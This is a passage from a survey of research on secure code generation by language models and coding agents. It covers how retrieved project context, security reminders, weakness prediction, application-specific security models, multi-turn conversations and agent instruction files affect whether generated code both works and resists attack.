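Selection methods differ in several ways at once, including length and order, so Yu and colleagues also tested three of the models after editing single elements of a context. Removing one kind of safeguard from the experts' context lowered the joint pass rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points. The largest drop came from removing functions that perform a risky operation safely. On access-control tasks, removing only the code that defines who is allowed to do what lowered the rate by 11.3 points.

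A shorter prompt doesn't explain these drops, since replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length caused nearly as large a drop. Of the secure programs lost, 56% to 62% became working but vulnerable, and the rest stopped working. It makes sense that some stopped working, because a safeguard can also do something the program needs, such as opening files.

Adding missing safeguards to the best functionality-oriented context raised the joint rate by 5.9 points. Placing the safeguard in the middle of the context lowered the rate by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 at 64,000. Giving the safeguard a neutral name throughout the project lowered it by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise some safeguards by names such as "check_permission".

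In 74 tasks, the project also contains an insecure example, meaning code that handles the same untrusted input without the check and has the same vulnerability. When the researchers added one such example to the experts' context and left the safeguard in place, the share of working but vulnerable programs rose by 6.3 points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. Insecure examples may be why larger contexts stop helping. When one similarity search supplied 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the share of contexts with an insecure example rose from 41% to 90%, and the joint rate fell from 16.6% to 14.6%.

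*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the same effect on newer models working as agents. In each of the 96 tasks in the first experiment, an agent added a web backend to a repository that already held other applications, which it didn't need for the task. Insecure applications lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no other applications in the repository, and secure ones raised it. Applications whose weaknesses could not occur in the new backend made little difference. The agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns, rather than write less secure code in general because the project is insecure.

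The second experiment uses 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. Agents have to write the same missing code in both versions of a task, but similar code elsewhere in the project is more secure in one version than in the other, for example because it has a bounds check. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was less secure, and even the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in that version.

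The 35.4-point gap is between a good and a bad example, while the 3.4-point gap is between bad examples and none. In the C and C++ tasks, the similar code is also an obvious template for the missing lines. The generated code in those tasks had to build and resist the attack but did not have to pass functional tests, so the larger gap is not a difference in how often code passes both functional and security tests.

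Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review and explain their vulnerable code. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases when reviewing the code, and said they had followed other code in 76.5% when explaining it. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it is consistent with an experiment in which only the other code changed. The review result suggests that many of these failures did not come from ignorance of the weakness, although a request to look for bugs is a strong hint.

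### The OpenEMR patient record

In the OpenEMR task, a model can fail to find the rule, or find it and fail to apply it. The permission for amending patient records is in a different file from the missing code. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2732* (2022), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the original flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10.

| Context | Secure programs out of 18 |
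|---|---|
| Target file alone | 0 |
| General security knowledge | 1 |
| Code picked by Claude Code | 3 |
| Path from untrusted input to sensitive operation | 6 |
| Safeguards and path marked by experts | 12 |

Similarity searches tended to retrieve the neighbouring amendment pages, which have no permission check, and the models imitated them. When given general security advice, models mostly required either just a login or administrator rights, both of which are wrong here. Claude Code found the file with the permission but ranked it below the pages without a check. Path tracing linked the request to the form that sends it, followed the request to the database write and retrieved the permission check.

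The experts' context gave every model the rule, but six of the 18 programs still failed. Four of those six applied the right rule too late, checking the permission only after the program had processed the request.

### Finding a safeguard and using it

The same shift appears across the benchmark. Yu and colleagues sorted the working but vulnerable programs by what had gone wrong. With functionality-oriented context, about 21 of every 100 generated programs were vulnerable and had no adequate safeguard in their context. With the two security-aware methods, this fell to 12, but vulnerable programs whose context contained a safeguard that the model ignored or misused rose from 11 to 21 per 100. Some programs fall into more than one category, but the results show that better retrieval doesn't ensure the model uses safeguards correctly. Even with the experts' context, 60% of the working programs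 were vulnerable.

Agents choose their own context, so the researchers also ran three combinations of agent and model on every task, three times each. The agents could read and run the whole project but edit only the gap.

| Agent and model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Runs that saw the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 16.6% | 29% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 16.1% | 27% |
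| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 18.4% | 36% |

The agents read 16 to 26 times as much project code as the selection methods supplied. This raised the functional rate by 2.7 to 7.1 points over the best functionality-oriented method for the same model, but changed the joint rate by −1.3 to +0.5 points. The agents' searches help explain the difference, since about 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept.

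Of the runs that saw the safeguard, 41% didn't use it.

| What happened in the run | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| Never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |
| Saw it but did not use it | 15.8% |
| Saw it and used it | 34.5% |

By these figures, only about 18% of all runs both found and used the safeguard. Most runs failed to find it, so finding it was a bigger problem for these agents than using it. But finding it helped little unless the agent also used it, and even when the agent did, about two-thirds of the programs failed at least one test.

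The agent results are correlational. Safeguards that are easy to find may belong to easier tasks, and agents that use them may also do better work in other ways. The agent study also didn't track whether a safeguard was still in the agent's context when it made its last edit, so some of the 41% may have lost it by then. The removal experiments are stronger evidence that safeguards matter, because the researchers controlled what the model saw.

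Agents have a similar difficulty with ordinary bugs. *ContextBench* (2026) covers 1,136 tasks in which agents resolve reported issues, and experts marked the code needed for each. Agents often opened that code but did not use it in their final patch. Five agents running GPT-5 opened 61% to 73% of the necessary files on average. These figures are not directly comparable with the 27% to 36% of runs that saw a safeguard, but they fit the idea that agents are better at finding the code that makes a program work than the code that makes it secure.

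CASE-Bench has limits that apply to all these results. Half of its CVEs date from 2020 or earlier, so models may have seen the repairs in training. Rewriting 40 tasks without changing what the code does moved the joint rate by at most 1.6 points, which suggests memorisation had little effect but can't rule it out. The tasks are also concentrated in a few projects, with six supplying 67 of the 145.

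The restriction to one gap probably matters more. The researchers excluded vulnerabilities whose repair changed more than ten files or whose code had no single coherent region to remove. The agents also couldn't repair a nearby unchecked page or move a permission check into shared code, as an agent in normal use could. In tasks whose repair changed several files, 14% of the working but vulnerable programs had a check inside the gap and still relied on an unchecked value from outside it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about features that spread across a project.

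### Similar experiments in Java, C and C++

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of retrieval on 105 Java tasks from 30 projects. One searched for functions with similar words, another searched for functions with similar meaning, and the third followed the flow of data. Retrieval helped five models write more working code but did little for security. Without retrieval, no model wrote code that both worked and was secure on more than six tasks (6%). The best result with retrieval was eight tasks (7.6%), and a difference of two tasks is too small to show that retrieval helped.

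Data-flow retrieval often did worse than the text searches, which seems to contradict the result for path tracing in CASE-Bench. Wang and colleagues explain that data-flow retrieval left out helper functions and class definitions that the code needed to compile. In CASE-Bench, the model always had the whole target file, which may have supplied some of these. Better security could also do little to raise the joint rate on the Java tasks, because the best model without retrieval wrote working code for only 16% of them.

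The evidence from RealSec-bench is also narrower because log injection accounts for 56% of its tasks. Its security verdicts come from static analysis rather than attacks on the code, with a panel of language models to reject false alarms.

*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) contains 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. Each task has the developers' own functional tests and a security test, which is an input that made the vulnerable version crash. The researchers gave 29 models five retrieved functions each, and gave 15 agents access to the whole repository.

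| Model | Setup | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Retrieved functions | 47.5% | 32.4% | 32% |
| OpenAI o3 | OpenHands agent | 76.4% | 53.5% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Retrieved functions | 54.1% | 39.3% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands agent | 79.6% | 51.3% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retrieved functions | 52.2% | 31.1% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code agent | 74.5% | 50.3% | 32% |

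Having the models work as agents raised the joint rate here by 13.7 points on average, far more than in CASE-Bench. Most of the increase came from the models writing more code that worked. The share of working code that was vulnerable fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose for GPT-5 and hardly changed for o3.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working code for about 74% of the tasks in both benchmarks, but its joint rate was 50.3% in SecRepoBench and 18.4% in CASE-Bench. One likely reason for the gap is that SecRepoBench consists largely of memory errors, which a local check can often prevent, and includes only vulnerabilities that the developers repaired within a single function. This can't fully explain the gap, because memory-safety tasks were also hard in CASE-Bench, with a joint rate of only 26% even with the experts' context.

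Shen and colleagues also tested older models with keyword search, semantic search and the target file alone. No method was best for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with semantic search, at 33.3%. OpenAI's o1 did best with only the target file, at 31.1%, and fell to 23.6% with keyword search.

Their analysis of individual failures includes both kinds of problem. In hunspell, a spelling checker, o3 working as an agent could read the code that indexed into a word but didn't check that the index was within the word's length. In the image library ImageMagick, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to limit the number of points in a curve. The project has a function for this, but it wasn't in the context, so the model used a constant that doesn't exist and the code failed to compile. The benchmark counts that as a functional failure, although the model had recognised that a limit was needed.

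## Experiments that change what the instructions say

Researchers can separate capability failures from specification failures by keeping the task the same and changing only the instructions. They first did this with people.

### How programmers store passwords

A well-built website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse, and the site mixes in a random value called a salt so that identical passwords give different hashes. A site that stores the passwords themselves works just as well in normal use, but anyone who steals its database can read them.

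Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, had 20 computer science students write the registration feature of a university social network. They asked half of the students to store the passwords securely and said nothing about security to the others, who all stored them as plain text. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that when the team extended the experiment to 40 students, 14 of the 20 who received the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, found that freelance programmers also protected passwords significantly less often when nobody asked them to.

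The instruction contained no technical help, so many of the students who left the passwords unprotected could probably have tried to protect them. In Farinha's terms, this was largely a specification failure. The comparison with models is rough, though, because attempting secure storage is easier than writing code that withstands an attack. This instruction also specified what to protect, whereas a general request for secure code leaves the programmer to work that out.

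*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini et al., 2026) repeated the task with 21 students and 80 freelancers, who were free to use AI assistants. Each participant received an instruction to store the password securely, an instruction to use an AI tool, both or neither. Many participants used an assistant without being told to, and they often neglected security unless the instructions mentioned it. Among the freelancers, the security instruction still improved the results significantly, and those who received both instructions scored higher than people who used no assistant. The students took part in 2023, so their results reflect much older assistants than today's.

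### Clearer requests that still don't mention security

A request can also become more informative without mentioning security. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 165 small Python tasks. The versions range from a clear request like one from an expert engineer to a vague one like a beginner's, with gaps and occasional contradictions. They are similar in length, and none contains security advice or suggests an unsafe method. Ten models wrote the code, and an automated review checked the working programs for flaws.

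| Type of weakness | Vulnerable share, clearest request | Vulnerable share, vaguest request |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% |
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Failure of a protection mechanism | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Injection and similar flaws | 31.3% | 30.8% |

Access control may depend so heavily on clarity because a full description of a feature usually includes who uses it and for what, which is much of the security policy. Injection flaws come from how the code builds a query or a page, which a better description of the feature doesn't change.

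Wang and colleagues also had the models review and repair their own code in the role of a security expert. For the vaguest requests, this lowered the access-control figure only from 49.8% to 42.4%, far less than a clear description would have. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automated review behind them ran no attacks, but the trend was the same when the researchers reworded and reordered the requests. The long specifications in the Last Secure Code Benchmark are near the clear end of this scale, so people who send an agent two vague lines may get weaker access control than that benchmark's results suggest.

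### One sentence asking for secure code

General reminders have had very different effects. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that a reminder raised the joint pass rate of three of the four models by 15 to 21 points. In CASE-Bench, Yu and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points. In a third experiment, a sentence about SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customer data, raised scores on a compliance checklist by 23 to 50 points.

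The checklist result is partly due to scoring, because a checklist gives credit for each item met, while the joint pass rate gives none for partial success. "SOC 2" is also more specific than "secure", because it refers to a standard whose expectations a model may have seen many times in training.

The gain in CASE-Bench was small even though there was room for a larger one. With only the target file as context, about 44% of all generated programs worked but were vulnerable. The 1.3-point gain is equivalent to securing about 3% of those programs, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol's gain in the Last Secure Code Benchmark is equivalent to securing a third of that model's vulnerable programs.

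A more likely reason is that 104 of the 145 CASE-Bench tasks require a function or a rule from the project, which a reminder doesn't supply. The models also had to fill a gap of about ten lines without running any code, while the agents in the other benchmark wrote much more code and could test it. The choice of model also matters, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point from the reminder that helped the other three.

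One model's results on two benchmarks also suggest that the effect of asking for secure code depends on the task. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added such a request to the prompts of Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its joint pass rate, which counts only code that passes both functional and security tests, rose from 60.5% to 79.0% on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks, but only from 33.8% to 37.3% on the web backends of BaxBench. The CWEval figures count a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

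A security reminder can also make code work less well. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 CWEval tasks, five times each. One prompt asked the agent to verify that its code worked, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure. With the second prompt, the security pass rate rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the functional pass rate fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The rate of passing both rose by only 1.2 points, to 87.9%.

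*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study by the security company IOActive, found that adding the reminder "write secure code" lowered the security scores of seven out of nine models by 1 to 6 points. Only the two Claude models improved. Examples of secure and insecure code worked better than the reminder for all nine models and gave five of them their highest score. However, the scores come from automatic detectors that search the code for patterns, with no attacks or functional tests. The study's main ranking placed StarCoder2, an older open model with 15 billion parameters, above GPT-5.2, which makes it doubtful that the scores measure how well a model writes secure, working software.

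Reminding a model about security may change its stated reasoning more than its code. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) explain their reasoning before writing C++ functions from real requirements documents. Asking for secure and defensive code raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%, and the share of functions with a recognisable check from 23% to 39%. For at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, the researchers' automatic search found no check in the code.

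Security reasoning also increased about as much for requirements that had little to do with security (11.2 points) as for those involving things like passwords and permissions (9.8 points). These models are much weaker than current coding agents, but Kabanov saw a similar gap between plan and code in far larger models.

### Naming the likely weaknesses

If general reminders often fail because they don't identify the danger, naming the danger should work better. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method called BRACE. A language model, the selector, reads the coding task and lists the types of weakness that could plausibly arise. It isn't given the benchmark's answer or any generated code. The system discards any types that aren't in the CWE catalogue and adds the catalogue's description and recommended defences for the rest. The coding model then receives this text with the original task.

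| Added to the task | CWEval, six open models: functional | CWEval: joint | BaxBench, Gemma-4-31B: functional | BaxBench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.1% | 49.7% | 65.9% | 33.8% |
| Request for secure code | 80.8% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 37.3% |
| Predicted weaknesses (BRACE) | 78.9% | 69.6% | 62.0% | 42.2% |

Compared with the general request, BRACE added 7.7 points to the joint pass rate on CWEval and 4.9 on BaxBench, while the functional rate fell by two to three points. These gains came even though the selector's first three predictions included the tested weakness for only 58% of CWEval tasks. Some of its other predictions were closely related to the right weakness.

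Further experiments used CyberNative, a collection of coding questions that come with secure and insecure answers. The table gives the average share of code that a classifier rated safe, for four open models and three programming languages.

| Added to the question | Code rated safe |
|---|---|
| Request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Randomly chosen weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 44.2% |
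| Predicted weaknesses, numbers and names only | 88.0% |
| Predicted weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 91.2% |

The results with random weaknesses show that security vocabulary alone can't explain most of the improvement. The names-only result suggests that the models already knew most of the defences, since the prompt described none of them. Listing more weaknesses did not make up for poor predictions. Results were best with three to five weaknesses, and with 100 the share of C++ code that was safe fell below 40%.

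These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary requests. Some of the CyberNative questions are explicit requests for unsafe code, such as copying a long string into a ten-character buffer with a function that doesn't check the length. The model can write safe code for these only by departing from the instructions, which is different from noticing a requirement that nobody stated. The evaluation also had no functional tests, and the classifier agreed with human annotators on only 84% of a sample of generated Python programs. The CWEval and BaxBench results are better evidence, and they show much smaller gains.

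Information about weaknesses can also make a model's code too strict. In one CWEval task, a function stores user-supplied values for a web response header. When the prompt had no security text, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that stored each value unchecked, so an attacker could use a line break to add header lines. Al Mamun and Uddin then gave the model a general request for secure code and five weakness records from the CWE catalogue. The resulting code blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages such as "en-US, en;q=0.9".

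They compared this approach with their own method, SecGent, on all 119 CWEval tasks. The open-model figures are averages over four models.

| Added to the task | Open models: functional | Open models: security | Open models: joint | Claude Sonnet 5.5: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Request for secure code and five weakness records | 69.5% | 70.4% | 61.9% | 86.6% |
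| SecGent | 79.6% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 92.1% |

The records raised the open models' security by about 16 points and lowered their functional rate by 3.5 points. Almost all of that drop came from the two Qwen models, and the other two open models' rates hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's functional rate rose from 84.7% to 89.6%, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

To choose records, SecGent first has a model describe how someone might write the requested function insecurely, then searches the catalogue with that description. The right weakness was among the first five records for 89% of the tasks, compared with 47% for a simple search on the task itself. SecGent also instructs the coding model not to change required behaviour because of a possible weakness, then tests the code and lets the model repair it. On the open models, SecGent's joint rate is ten points higher than the simpler method's.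 The repairs account for only about two of those points, so most of the advantage must come from the choice of records and the wording of the instructions.

Both BRACE and SecGent work from a general catalogue of weaknesses, so neither can supply rules that are particular to one project.

### A security model for one application

In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex, working as an agent, build the backend of a tennis court booking system from three versions of the instructions. All three described the functions and the programming interface in detail. The first had no explicit security requirements. The second added OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a general list of security requirements, and the third instead added a security model written for this application.

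The security model is a chain of linked entries that starts with the system's users, data and operations and lists the threats to them. Each threat leads to a requirement, each requirement to a rule for the code, and each rule to a test. For a court booking, the threat might be that another player cancels it. The requirement would then be that only the owner or an administrator may cancel, the rule would be to compare the user with the owner before cancelling, and the test would have a second player try to cancel the booking. A reviewer can follow the chain backwards to see why a check exists.

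The researchers ran 221 tests that the agent never saw, and repeated the experiment three times for each version of the instructions. Without security text, the backends failed 50, 50 and 48 tests. With ASVS they failed 42, 43 and 42, and with the security model 36, 37 and 36. The paper compares the modal (most frequent) count for each version.

| Category | Tests | Failures without security text | Failures with ASVS | Failures with the security model |
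|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Conformance to the programming interface | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Protection of administrator accounts | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ten other categories | 72 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 221 | 50 | 42 | 36 |

The security model's advantage over ASVS is almost entirely in business logic and administrator accounts, where its rules are specific to the application. For example, managers may change only the courts they manage, nobody may demote the last administrator, and a finished booking must stay closed. A general standard can require authorization without including any of these rules. ASVS did just as well on input validation, where similar checks suit most applications.

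Not all the failures are vulnerabilities. Many tests check ordinary functions, and some failures are only replies in the wrong format. If the agent refuses a forbidden action but sends the wrong kind of error message, it fails a test even though the application is safe. The improvement also doesn't mean that the result was secure. Even the best backends failed 36 tests, so none would have counted towards a joint pass rate.

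It's also unclear how much of the gain came from new information. The method derives the security model from the specification, but it can also draw on an organisation's policies and includes a review by experts. The experts may have added the rule about the last administrator, in which case the agent did better because it was given the answer, or the rule may have followed from the specification, and the agent could have worked it out but didn't. The experiment has no condition that separates these possibilities.

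The same team designed the security model and the evaluation, and tried them on one application with one agent. The three runs gave very similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that a hospital system or a large old codebase would benefit as much.

Grynets and colleagues also tested whether a language model can write most of such a document. They described the users, components, data flows and trust boundaries of a system that isolates web browsers, but withheld an existing list of 11 threats and 6 risks. The model's security model fully covered five of the threats and four of the risks, and partly covered the rest. A draft like this could save an expert time, but the researchers judged the matches by hand and did not use this security model to generate code. Their result fits Kabanov's finding that writing a threat model first helped models write secure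 code.

People seem to gain less from writing a specification first. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) tested whether asking programmers to do so makes them store passwords more securely. It did, but only slightly (p = 0.027, with an effect size of 0.21 on a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for the largest possible). Overall, 38% of the programmers hashed the passwords and 14% used a salt, yet they generally believed that they were storing passwords correctly. Programmers who don't think of an attacker when they write the specification can leave out the same requirements there as in the code.

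### Deployment, attackers and questions

No published experiment appears to keep a coding task fixed and change only the request's description of the deployment or the likely attackers. The security model for the tennis courts includes roles and trust boundaries, but the agent received them together with ready-made requirements and rules for the code. BRACE names weaknesses but does not specify who might exploit them or where the program will run.

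Such an experiment could use the download function. One request would say that the function is for a script on the programmer's own computer, and another would say that customers will use it over the internet. The tests would have to check that the public version keeps strangers out and that the private version still opens any file its owner chooses. Without the second check, a model that always writes the strictest code would get full marks while ignoring the deployment. That is a real possibility, given that the reminder in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment increased security reasoning about equally whether or not the requirement called for it.

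There also appears to be no published test of whether models ask about a missing deployment or threat model before they write code. Grynets and colleagues warn that if a specification leaves out roles, ownership rules or permissions, the security model generated from it may contain invented assumptions. Their coding agent worked only from documents and had no one to question. Researchers could adapt *SWE-Clar*, which covers software requirements in general, by giving its simulated client a security rule that appears in neither the request nor the code. They could then record how often the agent asks a question that brings out the rule.

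## Studies of requirements set in earlier turns, project files and reviews

In the experiments described so far, any security instruction came with the task. On a real project, people often make a security decision once and expect all later code to follow it. A programmer may tell an agent at the start of a conversation that customers must never see each other's reports, then spend ten messages on the layout of the download page. A team may put the rule in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents read at the start of every session. A reviewer may reject one download function because it logs nothing, and expect the next one to log.

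Other decisions allow something that would normally be a flaw. Suppose reviewers let a test server provide reports without a login because it holds invented data and only the office network can reach it. The exception covers only that server. Applying it to the public service would be as serious a mistake as forgetting a rule. Researchers have studied forgotten rules far more than misapplied exceptions.

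### Conversations of several turns

In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on coding tasks split across several requests. They took 792 tasks from BaxBench and SecCodePLT, a collection of short security-related coding tasks, and used GPT-4o to turn each task into three conversations of three requests. In the expansion conversation, each request adds functionality. In the editing conversation, the user changes an earlier request. In the refactoring conversation, the user asks the model to reorganise the code without changing what it does.

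One original task asks for a function that runs a system command chosen by the user. The expansion version starts with commands that take no arguments, then allows one argument, then any number. In the editing version, the user first wants a fixed command, then changes their mind. Every conversation ends with the same goal as the original task, so its functional and security tests still apply to the final code. The researchers did not test the code from the first two turns.

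| Model | One request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1% | 29.0% | 35.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 52.5% | 27.2% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |

These joint pass rates fell in all three kinds of conversation, with the largest drop in expansion conversations. Running GPT-5 inside an agent framework (Codex, OpenHands or Aider) made the drop larger, partly because mistakes such as creating the wrong files compounded from turn to turn.

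Much of the drop came from code that no longer worked. Claude Opus 4's functional pass rate fell from 64.6% for single requests to 45.5% in expansion conversations, nearly as far as its joint rate. The share of its working code that was vulnerable also rose, from 20% to 32%. In refactoring conversations that share was 19%, about the same as for single requests. These conversations usually give the full specification in the first turn. The result is therefore some evidence that models keep following an early requirement for two more turns, at least when their own code already reflects it.

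The difficulty in expansion seems to lie in building on code that the model wrote before it knew the final goal. On the SecCodePLT tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini had a joint rate of 56.8% with single requests and 38.7% in expansion. Longer prompts don't explain the drop, because the rate was 58% when two unrelated tasks came first and 51.8% when the researchers joined the three expansion requests into one long request.

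In a pilot with 50 tasks, o4-mini's joint rate was 54% for single requests, 48% over three turns and 38% over ten. The other two models lost only two more tasks when the number of turns rose from three to ten.

Rawal and colleagues tested whether the timing of security advice matters by adding a short note about the likely vulnerability and its fix at different points in the expansion conversations.

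| Model | No note | Note in first turn | Note in last turn | Note in every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30.6% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| o3 | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.0% | 28.9% | 25.5% | 28.5% |

The three OpenAI models did slightly better when the note came last, and DeepSeek-V3 did better when it came first. No position made up for the loss from splitting the task, since o4-mini's best result here was still 14 points below its rate for single requests without a note. Repeating the note sometimes made the code worse. In one conversation, o4-mini wrote a correct list of secure algorithms, then rewrote it when the note appeared again, and the final code crashed.

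The benchmark is weaker evidence about forgetting than it appears. In one of the paper's examples of a forgotten security instruction, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted insecure algorithms for signing messages. But the last request had told it to reject them, so the model ignored a current instruction. A proper test of forgetting would state a rule once and check many turns later whether the model still follows it.

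Coding tools often have models send only the changed lines instead of rewriting the program. When models did this in editing conversations, the joint rates of all six models tested fell by 2 to 20 points, and more of their programs worked but were vulnerable.

Nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on the models of late 2026. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the newest versions it tested of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama write more code that both works and is secure than the oldest. However, its tasks are single requests, so it doesn't show whether the drop over several turns has shrunk.

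The only relevant evidence on longer sessions concerns agents in general. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep following instructions to do something, and that restating a prohibition restores compliance. If coding agents behave the same way, they would still follow "log every download" after they had stopped obeying "never log the reader's name".

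### Security rules in instruction files

An instruction file avoids some of this problem because the agent rereads it each session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a count of 22,854 popular GitHub projects, 26.3% of which contained instructions for agents.

Most project instruction files probably contain no security rules. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files and classified a random sample of 332 by hand. Security came up in 14.8% of the sample and testing in 75.9%. For *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues classified passages by hand in 65 rule files for the code editor Cursor, and about 4.4% of those passages concerned security. That figure is a share of passages rather than files, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14.8%.

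Writing down a security rule also does not enforce it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 CLAUDE.md files and found 870 passages with security rules. Claude Code has built-in controls that can block an action outright, but only 4% to 16% of the rules matched one, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. For example, a built-in control can block the command "npm publish", but none can enforce a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because someone has to judge what counts as a secret. Compliance with rules like that depends on how the model interprets them.

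Old rules also tend to stay in the files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers added instructions far more often than they removed them, and that the typical change deleted fewer than 15 words. An exception could easily remain in a file after the reason for it has gone.

### Effects on task completion and on security

The two best-known experiments with instruction files measured only whether agents complete ordinary programming tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and model-written files lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. The model-written files also raised costs by at least 20%.

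The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. An equally concrete security rule might therefore work well, but the researchers did not test security and left that question to later work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, gave Claude Code different rule files for 58 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 50.0% of the tasks with no rules and 63.8% with either expert-chosen rules or rules from randomly chosen files. The rules that helped individually were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code. These gains are uncertain, since Claude Code solved 60.3% with no rules in another of the study's experiments, also with 58 tasks. The paper's "safety" rules cover things like leaving unrelated files alone, so its results don't show whether a rule file makes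 code more secure.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, looked for bugs with security consequences in small applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. The four agents wrote none of the bugs that the study checked for, with or without a one-page rules file, so the file could not improve on that result. One rule in the file called for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, while another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. With the file, OpenAI's Codex added the keys although the tasks didn't mention them, and its pass rate on hidden functional tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

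*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) has the most direct design. It gives three agents the same 36 SecRepoBench tasks and changes only the instruction file. The researchers wrote each file for one type of weakness, such as reading past the end of a buffer, so the experiment does not test a team's own rules. *Harness-IF* (2026) tests whether coding agents obey individual rules in project files and prompts, but none of its seven families of rules concerns security. Researchers have therefore done little to test whether the security rules in real instruction files make agents' code safer.

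### Whether a reviewer's finding lasts

Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it enters the project. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 58.2% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories received no explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

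*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Santos, 2026) classified about 4% of more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests as security-related, and found that projects merged these less often and took longer to review them than other pull requests. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) counted 675 in a collection of the same size, or about 2%, so the share depends heavily on the definition. Some of those 675 introduced new weaknesses, including injection and path traversal. Neither study was designed to test whether an agent avoids a mistake after a reviewer has pointed it out.

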